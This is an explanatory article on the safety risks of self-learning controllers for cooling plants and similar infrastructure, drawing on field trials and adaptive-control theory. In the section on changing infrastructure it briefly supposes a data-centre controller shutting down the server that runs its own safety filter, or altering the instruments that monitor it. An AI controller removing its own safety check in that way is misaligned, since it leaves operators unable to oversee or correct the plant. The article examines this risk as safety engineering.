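# Risks of self-learning control systems that change the infrastructure they manage

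## What is a self-learning controller, and what is its validated envelope?

A self-learning controller is software that runs a physical or digital system and keeps revising how it does so, using data from that system. Engineers have tried such controllers on cooling plants, power grids and data networks, where weather, demand and equipment wear keep changing. Some can also rearrange the system, for instance by switching machines in and out. The safety problem is that people test a controller at one moment, on one arrangement of equipment, and the controller and the equipment may both change afterwards.

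The idea of a self-learning controller is older than today's neural networks. An aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel, and adaptive control, an established branch of control engineering, handles such changes by re-estimating a few numbers during the flight. A neural network can have billions of these adjustable numbers, or parameters. This matters for safety because, as Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Online Active Learning Architecture for Safety-Critical Control Systems*, strict proofs that an adaptive system settles down normally exist only for a limited number of variables.

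### The control loop

Control engineers call any system under control a plant, whether it is a power grid or the cooling system of a large building. In a building's cooling plant, chillers (large refrigeration machines) cool water, and pumps send that water round the building to take up heat from the indoor air. A second loop of water, the condenser loop, carries the heat from the chillers to cooling towers outside. The controller is the software that repeatedly reads measurements from the plant, chooses an action and carries it out. Its policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions.

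Most chiller plants run on a policy that engineers wrote by hand, a list of rules for when to start each machine and what targets to give it. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) replaced this policy with a learned one on alternate days at two real sites, a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, their controller read 50 measurements, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on, and chose an action with 12 components. Some components were set points, the target values that the equipment holds by itself, and others turned machines on or off.

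The building's management system checked each action for safety and could alter it before it reached the machines. A safety filter is a separate check that alters or blocks an action when a model predicts that the action would break a limit. The hand-written rules also stayed in place as a fallback controller, which is a simpler, validated controller that takes over when the learning one is off. An override is a human's power to replace, stop or reverse the controller's actions.

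### One step of learning

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns its policy by trying actions and adjusting towards those that earn a higher numerical reward. Luo and colleagues set the reward to the negative of the chiller plant's energy use, so using less energy earned a higher reward. Their neural network estimated, for any state of the plant and any candidate action, how much power the plant would draw over a fixed period afterwards. The policy discarded actions that seemed likely to break a limit, then favoured the remaining action with the lowest estimate.

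In an example with invented numbers, the network predicts that the plant will draw an average of 408 kilowatts if the controller leaves the condenser water at its present temperature, and 410 kilowatts if it lowers the temperature. The policy would therefore normally leave the temperature unchanged. But the controller sometimes explores, which means it tries an action it does not currently rate best in order to learn from the result. This time it lowers the temperature, and the plant draws only 380 kilowatts. The prediction was 30 kilowatts too high, so the training step moves it a tenth of the way towards the measurement, to 407. This correction of less than one per cent is enough to change what the plant does, because 407 is below the 408 predicted for the present temperature, and the policy will choose colder water the next time the same state occurs.

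The real system processed examples in batches rather than one at a time. A month of operation produced about 10,000 examples. Several networks learned from the same data, and the controller used their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. It favoured actions on which the networks disagreed when it was exploring, and scored them lower otherwise.

A self-supervised controller has no need of a reward for its learning step. It learns to predict the plant from its own unlabelled operating records, and it acts on the predictions. Shen and colleagues describe the cycle as prediction, evaluation and correction. If y is the measurement and ŷ the prediction, the error is e = y − ŷ, and each parameter θ changes by

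Δθ = λ × (∂ŷ/∂θ) × e

where λ is a small number that sets the speed of learning and ∂ŷ/∂θ is the sensitivity of the prediction to that parameter. Suppose a very simple model predicts that a chiller delivers θ kilowatts of cooling per kilowatt of electricity, with θ = 5. At 100 kilowatts of electricity it predicts 500 of cooling, and the meter shows 480. The error is −20 and the sensitivity is 100. With λ = 0.00002 the correction is −0.04, so θ falls to 4.96 and the same prediction becomes 496. The next measurement starts the cycle again.

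Shen and colleagues show that steps of this kind shrink the squared error as long as the plant and its inputs change slowly compared with the learning. Their architecture is a proposal, because they leave the full conditions for stability to a companion paper and tests on real tasks to later studies. They also acknowledge that in a large nonlinear system more than one set of parameters may bring the error to zero, so a controller can predict well even when its model of the plant is wrong.

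Luo and colleagues encountered a version of this problem. The hand-written rules had chosen many of the same actions throughout the historical data, and networks trained on those records often predicted energy use from the state of the plant alone, without using the action. Their predictions were accurate but didn't help the controller, which has to compare actions. The records lacked excitation, meaning variation in a plant's inputs rich enough for a learner to tell the plant's properties apart.

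*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) combines the two kinds of learning for a four-chiller plant at an Australian university. One network forecasts cooling demand from past demand and the weather. A reinforcement-learning policy uses the forecast to plan the flow of chilled water, carries out only the first step of the plan, and then plans again.

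### From fixed rules to learning in service

The least adaptive controllers follow fixed rules, like the hand-written list above, which change only when an engineer edits them.

The next type is the frozen controller, whose parameters came from learning but do not change between releases. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that beat champion human players of the driving game Gran Turismo. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation and then deployed it as a fixed controller. A frozen controller follows a fixed rule, but it still reacts to everything it measures. For example, a driving controller brakes for a corner, and a cooling controller would cool harder on a hot day.

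A further step is periodic offline retraining. Engineers train a new version away from the running plant, using data the old version collected, and release it separately. Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to permit only offline updates in certified operation.

The far end is learning in service, also known as online learning, in which the controller's parameters change while it runs the real plant. The parameters need not change at every measurement. *Neural Barriers* (2026) describes a design for safety-critical control in which the controller uses the most recently trained model while the next one is always in training.

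The cooling trials of Luo and colleagues fall between these last two arrangements. Their model retrained every day on all data up to that day, which looks like offline learning on a short cycle, but they also describe it as learning directly on the real system. How often a controller retrains matters less than whether anyone tests the new parameters before they are used to control the plant. A daily cycle leaves time for automatic checks and little else.

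### What a test result covers

A test examines a particular policy, and the controller's parameters determine that policy. In the worked example above, a small correction to one prediction reversed a decision, so passing a test before the correction does not prove that the corrected controller would pass. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) states that "Successful adaptation is not evidence that safety survived the update." *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023) lists chronic forgetting, in which a model does badly on tasks it had already learned, as a key risk of changing a network's weights after release. A controller that has spent a mild autumn learning to save energy could have become worse at handling the July peak, and this would not show up in the autumn's energy bills.

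Evidence therefore needs a version number. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) covers the documented arguments developers make for a system's safety. It recommends timestamps and automatic traceability to earlier versions, because each retraining may alter the risks. The algorithm in *Neural Barriers* does something similar. The controller keeps a record of recent data, which it uses to estimate how wrong its model may be. After every update, it empties the record and refills it with data that the new model has not trained on.

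Some updates probably do not require testing to start again from the beginning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that an updated component may need only a local check if it still keeps its contract with the rest of the system, although it treats the rules for deciding this as a matter for research. A local check helps most when the contract is narrow, as it is for a temperature sensor's software. The contract of a policy that sets all 12 components of the plant's action is hardly narrow, since it amounts to running the plant safely. A proof can sometimes do better than a test, because if engineers prove that a limit holds for every parameter value within some range, the result applies to every version within that range.

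The validated envelope is the set of combinations of operating condition (c), plant configuration (g) and controller version (v) for which tests or proofs show that the system meets its safety requirements. The situation at any moment can be written as a triple (c, g, v). If that triple is outside the envelope, the plant may still be safe, but no test or proof has shown this.

The established idea closest to a validated envelope is the operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system should work. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) explain in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that such a domain consists of the range of each parameter and the ways the parameters depend on one another. Ranges alone can mislead because they don't show which combinations were tested. For example, tests of the cooling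 plant might cover outdoor temperatures up to 38 °C and cooling loads up to 800 tons (a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts) but never both extremes at once, when the machines run closest to their capacity.

Christensen and colleagues would draw the boundary from recorded data instead. Each recorded operating point gives any new condition x a score α between 0 and 1, which falls with distance, and the scores combine as

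α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …

Two neighbouring points with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give a total of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition counts as inside if the total reaches a set threshold. A condition far from every record scores close to zero even when each of its parameters is within range. Someone must still establish that the recorded operation was safe, and the method can only use parameters that someone chose to record. A missing parameter can lead to what EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* calls a "novelty", a data point that looks as if it belongs to the domain only because the description of the domain lacks that parameter.

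### Three ways out of the envelope

The plant can enter untested conditions even if the controller is frozen. A heat wave does this within a day. Drift does it slowly, through gradual changes in the controller, the plant or the data that move the system away from what people validated. Luo and colleagues describe mineral scale and biofilms that foul a chiller's heat exchangers over months to years, and temperature sensors that lose calibration.

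A self-learning controller can become an untested version of itself, because its parameters can change even if the weather and the machines are exactly as they were on the day of the test. A controller that retrains daily goes through about ninety versions in a three-month trial, so the trial's average result describes all the versions together and may not match the performance of any particular one.

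The third way a controller can leave its validated envelope is through a reconfiguration of the plant, after which the old tests no longer apply. Cleaning a fouled heat exchanger immediately makes a chiller more efficient. Recalibrating the sensors at one of the sites made their readings jump suddenly, and during the live experiment engineers several times changed the software that turned the controller's choices into commands. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots and similar machines, lists sensor replacement, firmware updates and network changes among the events that should prompt a new safety assessment. It warns that a claim about a deployed system "can lapse without an obvious failure".

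Each case requires a different safeguard. An alarm on outdoor temperature and cooling load will detect the heat wave, and a version log will record the new parameters. Neither will detect that a technician has opened a bypass valve between two water loops, unless someone has added that valve's position to the monitored variables.

### Three degrees of changing infrastructure

A technician opened the valve in that example, but a controller with enough authority could do the same. How much of the plant a controller can change depends on which equipment it can operate.

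The mildest change a controller can make is to move a set point. Luo and colleagues' controller learned to lower the condenser water set point in some situations. The cooling towers then used more power and the chillers used less, and total power use fell. A bad set point can still push the plant into untested conditions, but it doesn't change which machines the plant has or how the pipes connect them.

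A controller goes further when it reconfigures connections or capacity. The same controller could decide when to switch between mechanical cooling and free cooling, in which cold outdoor conditions cool the water with the compressors off. The two modes have different available actions and constraints, so a test in one is weak evidence about the other. Testers can cover such changes when there are few configurations, but the number grows quickly. Ten machines that can each be on or off allow 1,024 arrangements, and valve settings add more.

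The deepest degree is altering the sensors, software or computers on which the controller itself depends. In the cooling trials, people made changes of this sort, not the controller. But a controller that cools a data centre might also be allowed to shut down servers to reduce the heat. If one of those servers ran the controller's safety filter, an action chosen to save energy could remove the check on the next action. After a change of set point or the start of another chiller, operators can judge the result with the same instruments as before. Once the controller can alter those instruments, or the program that interprets them, a normal reading is weaker evidence that the plant is normal.

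## Why let a controller keep learning while it runs the plant?

Freezing a controller at the version that passed its tests is the simplest way to avoid running an untested version. But this keeps only one part of the triple (c, g, v) constant, while the weather, the load and the machines continue to change.

### What freezing costs

In the cooling trials of Luo and colleagues, the chilled water had to stay at or below 45 °F (about 7 °C), as measured by a sensor in the shared supply pipe. The sensors inside the chillers read 2 °F higher than that one, so a chiller set to 45 °F delivered water at 43 °F, which was colder than necessary. The controller learned to choose 47 °F instead. If engineers had then stopped it from learning, and a technician had later recalibrated the chillers' sensors, the same set point would have produced water at 47 °F, above the limit, and the controller would have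 kept choosing it.

The energy use of whole buildings can drift too. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that estimates how much energy a 545-room hotel would use under its ordinary controls. In December 2025 the hotel used 26% more energy than a year earlier per unit of peak enthalpy, a measure of the heat and moisture in the outdoor air, and the model failed its test for bias. Refitting it on a longer record cut its error in total energy over a separate test period from 6.05% to 1.38%. This model is used only to measure savings, but a controller that planned with an equally old model would have relied on wrong predictions. Ali and colleagues refitted the model offline, so the result supports regular retraining but doesn't show that a controller has to learn while it runs the plant.

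Faults leave less time to release an updated controller. In *Deep-RL-based Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control*, Beňo trained a policy in simulation to hold a drone at a height of one metre. When Beňo made the simulated drone heavier or added a small constant push, the policy, which was no longer learning, missed its target completely.

A controller on an industrial network may have to adapt to an attacker. Ghanem (2026), in *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks*, simulated 1,000 attacks on a factory with 74 networked devices. With fixed defences, 24.7% of the attacks reached the production process. Rules that tightened security when an alarm crossed a threshold reduced this to 7.1%, and a reinforcement-learning policy that adjusted monitoring and access as evidence built up reduced it to 3.3%.

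That last figure gives only weak support for learning in service, because Ghanem's procedure trains the policy in a simulated network before use, and a frozen policy can react to evidence as well as any other. The case for learning in service is limited to changes that the training did not cover and that must be handled before the next release. Electronic Design's *"Reinforcement Learning" Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (2026) points out that engineers have to retune even conventional controllers from time to time as the plant drifts, which is a mild version of the same problem.

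### From advice to control at Google

Google began with a system that only gave advice. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on historical readings from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness, which is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would keep both within limits. Managers decided whether to act on each recommendation, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

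In tests on one live data centre, the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40%. Evans and Gao published a graph of a typical test day, with the recommendations switched on and then off. They did not report how long the tests ran or whether the networks changed during them.

Operators found the advice useful but laborious to carry out, so Google let the software act directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a controller that chose actions for several data centres every five minutes. It discarded low-confidence actions, and each site's control system checked the rest against local limits. Operators could switch from AI control back to the site's ordinary rules at any time. Google also restricted the controller's operating range, which gave up some savings for safety.

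One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, made the case for adaptation by saying, "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does." Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency compared with each site's record before AI control grew from 12% to around 30%, while the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to over 80 million.

The growing data set suggests that Google retrained the networks over time, but Gamble and Gao do not give a schedule or say what tests a new version had to pass. The rise may also have causes other than more learning. Fuenffinger praised the system's use of winter conditions to make colder water, and a comparison with past performance cannot easily separate the effect of a better policy from that of a run of cold months.

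Even the type of controller is in some doubt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source rules out ordinary predictive control. Luo and colleagues, who come largely from the same companies, describe their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. That makes reinforcement learning likely, but it does not show how often the parameters changed.

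### Daily learning on two commercial plants

The trials of Luo and colleagues are much better evidence, because their controller alternated daily with the hand-written rules. Each trial lasted three months. The researchers left out the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The controller used about 9% less energy than the rules at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned the rules beforehand, so they were probably a stronger baseline than the rules at an average building.

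The controller retrained daily and also used 5% of its decisions to explore on the live plant. It made a decision every five minutes, so about 14 of its 288 daily decisions were exploratory. It chose these from the actions it predicted would stay within the operators' limits.

The networks learned things from these experiments that they could not learn from the old records. Even after a redesign to make their predictions depend on actions, they failed to learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use. The team then trained only on data from days when the learned controller had run the plant, and discarded about ten times as much data from the hand-written rules. This is perhaps the best practical argument for learning on the plant, because retraining on records without excitation cannot replace trying new actions.

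The savings at one site grew as the trial went on. Luo and colleagues suggest that more data improved the model, but they also fixed software during the trial, and the cooler autumn weather left more room for savings. They could not separate these causes because a fair comparison of two versions required running both for a long time. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high loads, when the machines ran close to their capacity and the controller had fewer useful choices.

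### A month in an occupied house

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) came closer to comparing a learning controller with a fixed one. Each controller ran the heat pump of an occupied 1920s house in West Lafayette, Indiana. Both followed the method of model predictive control, which uses a model of the plant to plan ahead and makes a new plan after every step. They used the same simple kind of thermal model and changed the thermostat's set point once an hour.

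After installation, the predictive controller's thermal model stayed fixed, although a set procedure readjusted the weight it gave to comfort every 12 hours. The reinforcement-learning controller revised both its thermal model and its cost weights every midnight, and every two hours on the first day.

Each controller ran for about a month and produced 23 usable days of data. The baseline was 65 days of ordinary thermostat operation. After an adjustment for outdoor temperature, the learning controller saved 20.9% of the heat pump's energy (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 38.3%) and the predictive controller saved 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9%). These intervals are too wide to show which controller saved more. The controllers also ran in different winters, the predictive one in early 2023 and the learning one in early 2025.

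Part of the saving came from keeping the house colder. The average indoor temperature was 19.9 °C in the baseline period, 19.1 °C under predictive control and 18.3 °C under the learning controller. When Mulayim and colleagues removed the effect of lower indoor temperatures, the learning controller's saving fell to 8.0% and the predictive controller's to 11.3%, and the difference between the two was again not significant. The occupants reported discomfort three times under the learning controller. The first report came on the second day, after indoor temperatures had dropped, and the controller then quickly shifted its weights towards comfort. The other two came when the house was at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had asked for at that hour.

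Most of the learned parameters were still changing at the end of the month, and some had moved in strange directions. The parameter for the area through which sunlight warms the house fell below zero, which would mean that sunlight cools the rooms. The controller did not deliberately explore, so its data contained little variation that could help correct such an error. The house still remained habitable. A fixed rule blocked any set point below 17 °C, and the physical structure of the thermal model kept the controller from behaving erratically.

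Installers may be drawn to a learning controller mainly because it saves labour. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that a new house would take six engineer-days with the learning controller and nine with the predictive one. The saving comes from fitting the model automatically before installation, which would also work for a controller that does not learn in operation. The learning controller still needed upkeep once it was running, because it lost about seven days to five interruptions caused by failures of outside software and sensors.

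### The command that never arrived

Learning while running the plant also makes an ordinary communication fault more serious. The controllers in the Indiana house sent their set points to the thermostat over the internet, and a connection fault could stop a command from taking effect. The plant misses that command whether or not the controller is learning, but a learning controller may also update its model as if the command had taken effect.

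Suppose the house is at 18 °C and the controller sends a command to heat it to 20 °C, but the command never arrives. The log records the command, then an hour in which the house did not warm up. The midnight update uses this record, so the controller underestimates how strong the heating is. One such record does little harm, but a week of bad connections could teach the controller to heat too early or too hard. The energy bill would go up, and the log would not show that any commands had been lost.

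Mulayim and colleagues recommend a read-back check, in which the software reads the set point back from the thermostat and learns from the data only if the set point matches the command. They also list removing mismatched data as a step for future experiments, so their own month of learning may have gone ahead without the check. Even a matching set point doesn't show that the heat pump ran as planned. The thermostat in the house had its own sensor, in a different place from the controller's, and it often stopped the heat pump early. A read-back would have confirmed the set point every time without revealing that the heat pump had done less than the controller had predicted.

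Ali and colleagues found a similar fault in their hotel system. In tests, 78 of 104 cooling units reported that the learned controller was active when the software was sending no command. The recorder now stores the command the equipment executed, whichever controller issued it.

### Learning in the shadows

Ali and colleagues designed every part of their system that affects control to keep learning. A forecasting model predicts the next temperature at each cooling unit and takes one learning step every five minutes. The researchers fed it 18 months of recorded data from a hotel as if the readings were arriving live. Its average error was between 0.16 and 0.45 °C, depending on the type of unit, and the daily error showed no upward trend in the last 25 days. This is good evidence that a small model can keep learning for a long time without getting worse, at least when its mistakes don't affect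 any equipment.

The component that chooses valve positions has a weaker record. It is designed to learn from the recorded data at two o'clock every night, but so far it has run only in shadow: the software logs its choices while the ordinary controls operate the valves. The version that has shadowed 104 units since September 2026 started with learning switched off, and there are no energy savings to report. In a sixty-day replay, an early form of the nightly learner moved to valve openings 49 to 90 percentage points away from those of the controls it was meant to improve on. The current design therefore penalises a new policy for departing from the deployed one.

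### Correcting a flight controller online

Beňo, a master's student at Delft University of Technology, proposed a more limited kind of learning for the drone that missed its target. The method keeps two copies of the trained policy. One stays frozen, as a reference for what the controller achieved in training, and the other learns. A small model, which the software keeps refitting to recent measurements, predicts how the plant will respond:

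Δx(t+1) ≈ F × Δx(t) + G × Δu(t)

Here x is the state of the plant, such as its angle and speed, u is the control action, and Δ is the change from one time step to the next. F describes how changes in the state carry forward, and G describes the effect of the action. The learning copy adjusts its parameters to bring its predicted next state closer to the state the frozen copy would have reached in the training simulation.

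Beňo tested this on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to swing up and balance. A constant torque of 0.6 newton metres, 30% of the motor's maximum, pushed against it. The frozen policy failed to reach the upright position, while the learning copy got there along almost the same path as in training.

The method works only if the system can still physically follow the old path by taking different actions. The motor can apply at most 2 newton metres, and cancelling the disturbance takes an extra 0.6. The corrected policy can therefore apply 1.6 where the trained policy would have applied 1.0, but it cannot apply the 2.4 needed where the trained policy would have applied 1.8. An aircraft with a badly damaged wing probably could not follow its old path either, so its flight controller would need a new one.

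Beňo could not get the method to work on the drone, even in simulation. When successive states and actions were too similar, the measurements did not vary enough to estimate F and G. The software can stop updating the model when this happens, but the correction then relies on an old estimate. Smooth flight, though desirable, may therefore leave the learner with a poor model when a fault occurs.

### The case for learning in simulation

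Many practitioners would have expected these difficulties. Electronic Design describes the usual industrial practice, in which engineers train a controller in a digital twin (a detailed simulation of the plant), validate it extensively, allow limited online learning and then monitor it. Often the learning software only tunes a conventional controller, which still operates the equipment.

The main reason not to let a controller keep learning while it runs the plant is that exploratory actions can cause disruption. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) explains that researchers usually train in simulators first because exploration in an occupied building can make people uncomfortable. In a factory, it may stop production. Ghanem describes industrial controllers that have run the same packaging line for fifteen years and restart once a year, on networks where blocking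 one suspicious message may halt the line. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) says operators of the largest supercomputers will probably be reluctant to trust any optimiser they cannot inspect.

Policies trained in simulation have also done well in real buildings. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* reports a trial by Silvestri and colleagues, who trained an agent on a simplified model of a real building. Over a two-month cooling season, the agent controlled indoor temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller, without using more energy. Mulayim and colleagues cite a 30-day trial in a Swiss residential building, where such a policy cut energy use by 26 to 32% without reducing comfort.

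Mulayim and colleagues object that building an accurate simulator for every house brings back the engineering work that learning was supposed to remove. Ali and colleagues tried to build one from the hotels' records, but ordinary controls open a cooling valve when a room is hot, so the records pair open valves with hot rooms. A simulator that looked up similar past moments could reproduce that pairing and miss the cooling that the valve causes. On 26 of 45 units, their simulator also predicted that energy use would fall as the valve opened. The team corrected the energy error by adding physical rules and later gave up the simulator. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) adds that simplified assumptions about load are known to inflate simulated performance.

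Learning in service won't necessarily make up for a poor simulator either. *ADAPT* (2026), a study of controllers that transfer between climates, notes that fine-tuning a policy online offers limited guarantees once the weather and indoor loads fall outside the training range, which is when a frozen controller most needs updating.

### What the field data settle

| Trial | Sites and duration | Baseline | Energy saving | Did parameters change in operation? |
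|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and Gao | One data centre, duration not reported | Recommendations switched off | 40% of cooling energy | Not reported |
| Gamble and Gao | Several data centres, nine months | Performance before AI control | 12%, rising to about 30% | Probably, schedule not reported |
| Luo and colleagues | Two commercial sites, three months each | Tuned rules on alternate days | 9% and 13% | Yes, daily |
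| Mulayim and colleagues, learning controller | One house, one month | Ordinary thermostat operation two winters earlier | 20.9% | Yes, nightly |
| Mulayim and colleagues, predictive controller | Same house, about one month | Ordinary thermostat operation in the same winter | 18.1% | Thermal model fixed, comfort weight readjusted |

A controller can sometimes explore safely on a live cooling plant. Luo and colleagues tested one that updated its parameters daily and kept exploring throughout two three-month trials. It used less energy than well-tuned rules and stayed within the operators' limits about as often. However, it had a safety filter and a fallback controller, and the operators could tolerate small violations of some temperature limits. A power grid or a chemical plant may not have that tolerance, so applying this result to them would require further evidence.

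The same data do not show that learning in service produced the savings, because none of these trials alternated an updating controller with a frozen copy of itself. In the Indiana house, the controller with the fixed thermal model saved about as much energy as the learning controller and kept the occupants more comfortable.

The controlled trials were also too short to test whether a controller needs to keep learning as the plant wears. They ran for one to three months, so a frozen controller would have had little time to go out of date.

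## How can learning carry a controller outside the conditions it was tested for?

Trials of one to three months are also too short to reveal some of the ways learning itself can go wrong. Even with healthy equipment and ordinary weather, a learning rule can improve a controller's results for a long time while moving its parameters towards values that make the plant unstable. Control engineers worked out how this happens in the 1980s, using adaptive controllers with only one or two adjustable parameters, which are simple enough to analyse by hand.

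### A gain that can only rise

Suppose a controller has to hold the water level in a tank. The error x is the distance between the level and its target. A steady leak into the tank, d, pushes the error up, and the controller pushes back in proportion to the error. The strength of its response is the gain, k. The valve takes a time T to act, so the plant follows

dx/dt = d − k × x(t − T)

A higher gain leaves a smaller error. The learning rule therefore raises the gain for as long as any error remains:

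dk/dt = g × x²

where g sets the speed of learning. This is a sensible rule for a designer who doesn't know about the delay, because without it the tank would be stable at any positive gain.

Let d = 1, g = 1, T = 0.1 seconds and k = 1 at the start. The error soon settles where the controller's push cancels the leak, which means kx = 1, so x is roughly 1/k. Putting this into the learning rule gives dk/dt ≈ 1/k², and the solution is

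k³ ≈ 1 + 3t

| Time (seconds) | Gain k | Error x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 41 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 333 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 0.069 |
| 1,290 | 15.7 | 0.064 |

The loop becomes unstable at k = π/(2T), about 15.7. When the level oscillates once every 0.4 seconds, the valve's delay makes each correction a quarter of a cycle late. The level takes another quarter of a cycle to respond, because a tank accumulates flow. The correction therefore takes effect half a cycle late and adds to the swing it should oppose. At lower gains the swings still die out, but above 15.7 each one is larger than the last.

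The learning rule squares the error, so swings in either direction raise the gain, and a higher gain enlarges the swings. The gain can never come down, because the squared error is never negative.

An operator watching the error would see it shrink steadily until the loop failed. A ten-minute acceptance test would end with a gain of about 12 and an error of 0.08, and the controller would pass. The warning sign is that the gain keeps rising and never settles.

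A smaller leak only postpones the failure. For any d, the solution is k³ ≈ 1 + 3gd²t, so a leak one tenth as large takes a hundred times as long to make the loop fail, about 36 hours instead of 22 minutes. Freezing the gain at any point before the limit would have prevented the failure. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) describe this kind of slow instability as one that does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters.

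### Dynamics missing from the model

The unmodelled delay in the tank is a simple case of a general problem, because every physical plant has fast responses that its designers leave out of the model. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed how these omissions can affect adaptive controllers. The leading algorithms of the time had been proved stable, but only on the assumption that the designer knew, roughly speaking, how many stages of lag separate the plant's input from its output.

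Rohrs and colleagues simulated a plant with one slow response and one fast, well-damped response. The controller's design accounted only for the slow one. The controller multiplied the target signal by one adjustable number, k_r, and the measured output by another, k_y. The learning rule adjusted both numbers to make the plant behave like a chosen reference model.

Rules of this kind multiply the error by another signal in the loop and add up the product over time. The trouble starts when both contain an oscillation of the same frequency, because the product of two such oscillations usually has an average other than zero. If the error is a × sin(ωt + φ) and the other signal contains c × sin(ωt), the running total includes the term

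½ × a × c × t × cos φ

which grows for as long as the oscillation lasts. With a = 0.1, c = 0.5 and φ = 0, the parameter moves by 25 in 1,000 seconds. The hum of the mains supply is one possible source of such an oscillation.

In one simulation, the target was constant and a small, steady oscillation disturbed the output. The output appeared to settle, but k_y drifted until the system went unstable. In another, the target was zero and the disturbance constant, much as in the tank. The output again settled for a long time, with a persistent error, but the system failed within about 1,100 seconds. Rohrs and colleagues found that, with a constant target, k_y drifted at every disturbance frequency they tried. They also found that filtering the output or the error did not solve the problem.

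The system failed faster, and without any disturbance, when the target itself oscillated at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the plant's response lags by half a cycle. It went unstable within 20 seconds. A slightly larger oscillation at 8 radians per second caused no instability. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that such algorithms should be considered only where something else, such as a switch to a known stable backup controller, could guarantee stability.

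In a commentary printed with the paper, Karl Johan Åström, a control engineer at Lund, blamed poor excitation instead. A constant target provides only enough information to determine one number, but the controller was adjusting two, so they could end up anywhere along a curve of equally good pairs.

The simulated plant's equation implies that the output matches a constant target whenever k_r + k_y = 0.5. The starting values, k_r = 1.14 and k_y = −0.65, nearly satisfy this condition. The values k_r = 20.5 and k_y = −20 satisfy it exactly, but the loop is unstable when k_y is below about −17. The controller cannot distinguish the two pairs using data from steady operation, and small disturbances can push its parameters from the stable pair towards the unstable one.

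Åström's remedy was a target that varies slowly and strongly enough for the software to determine both numbers. If normal operation doesn't provide this variation, the software can add some or stop adapting. He summed this up as "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues accepted that such variation helps, but warned that the system may still tolerate only extremely small modelling errors or disturbances.

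The two explanations are complementary, because poor excitation allows the parameters to drift and disturbances cause the drift. Both conditions occur in a cooling plant that holds the same set point for days.

### Bursts and recoveries

Unlike the tank, which fails permanently, some other adaptive systems fail, recover and fail again. Brian Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) showed that several well-known algorithms for estimating a plant's coefficients could produce sudden bursts in the system's variables, which then subsided. According to Espana and Praly (1993), Anderson suggested that bursting under random disturbances results from target signals that lack persistent excitation, meaning variation that is rich enough and never dies away.

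During quiet operation, the parameters drift along a curve of equally good values until they cross into instability. The plant starts to oscillate, which supplies the excitation the learning rule needs to distinguish good values from bad. The rule then pulls the parameters back, the plant settles, and the drift begins again. An operator would see a long quiet spell followed by a short, violent disturbance that went away on its own, and could easily blame something outside the plant.

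Bursting has occurred in working equipment. An echo canceller on a telephone line learns how the line reflects speech and subtracts the predicted echo. *Bursting in adaptive hybrids* (Sethares, Johnson and Rohrs, 1989) describes a new fault that appeared when telephone engineers began to use cancellers on shorter circuits. The cancellers worked well for long periods, and then the signals briefly oscillated wildly. Using simplified models and simulations, Sethares and colleagues attributed the bursts to an imbalance of excitation and to having a learning filter inside a feedback loop.

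Rey, Bitmead and Johnson (1991), in *The dynamics of bursting in simple adaptive feedback systems with leakage*, found bursts in simple examples of adaptive control, echo cancellation and signal prediction when the inputs were not persistently exciting. The examples used leakage, a common safeguard against drift that keeps pulling the parameters back towards a fixed value, so this safeguard may still allow bursts.

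The sunlight parameter that fell below zero in the Indiana house looks like a milder case of drift under poor excitation, and the heating there never became unstable. The X-15 research aircraft used self-adjusting gains much earlier.

Later theory answered much of this criticism. In *Historical, generic and current challenges of adaptive control*, Anderson and Dehghani consider both bursting and the Rohrs example to be understood, and think strategies are available to reduce both problems. But each strategy has its own assumptions. Proofs based on excitation, for example, assume that the inputs stay rich enough, at suitable frequencies, to outweigh the disturbances.

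Another approach, projection, keeps the parameters inside a region chosen in advance. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use it to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants that do not change over time and whose internal states can all be measured. A chiller plant with fouling heat exchangers and a limited set of sensors doesn't meet either condition exactly.

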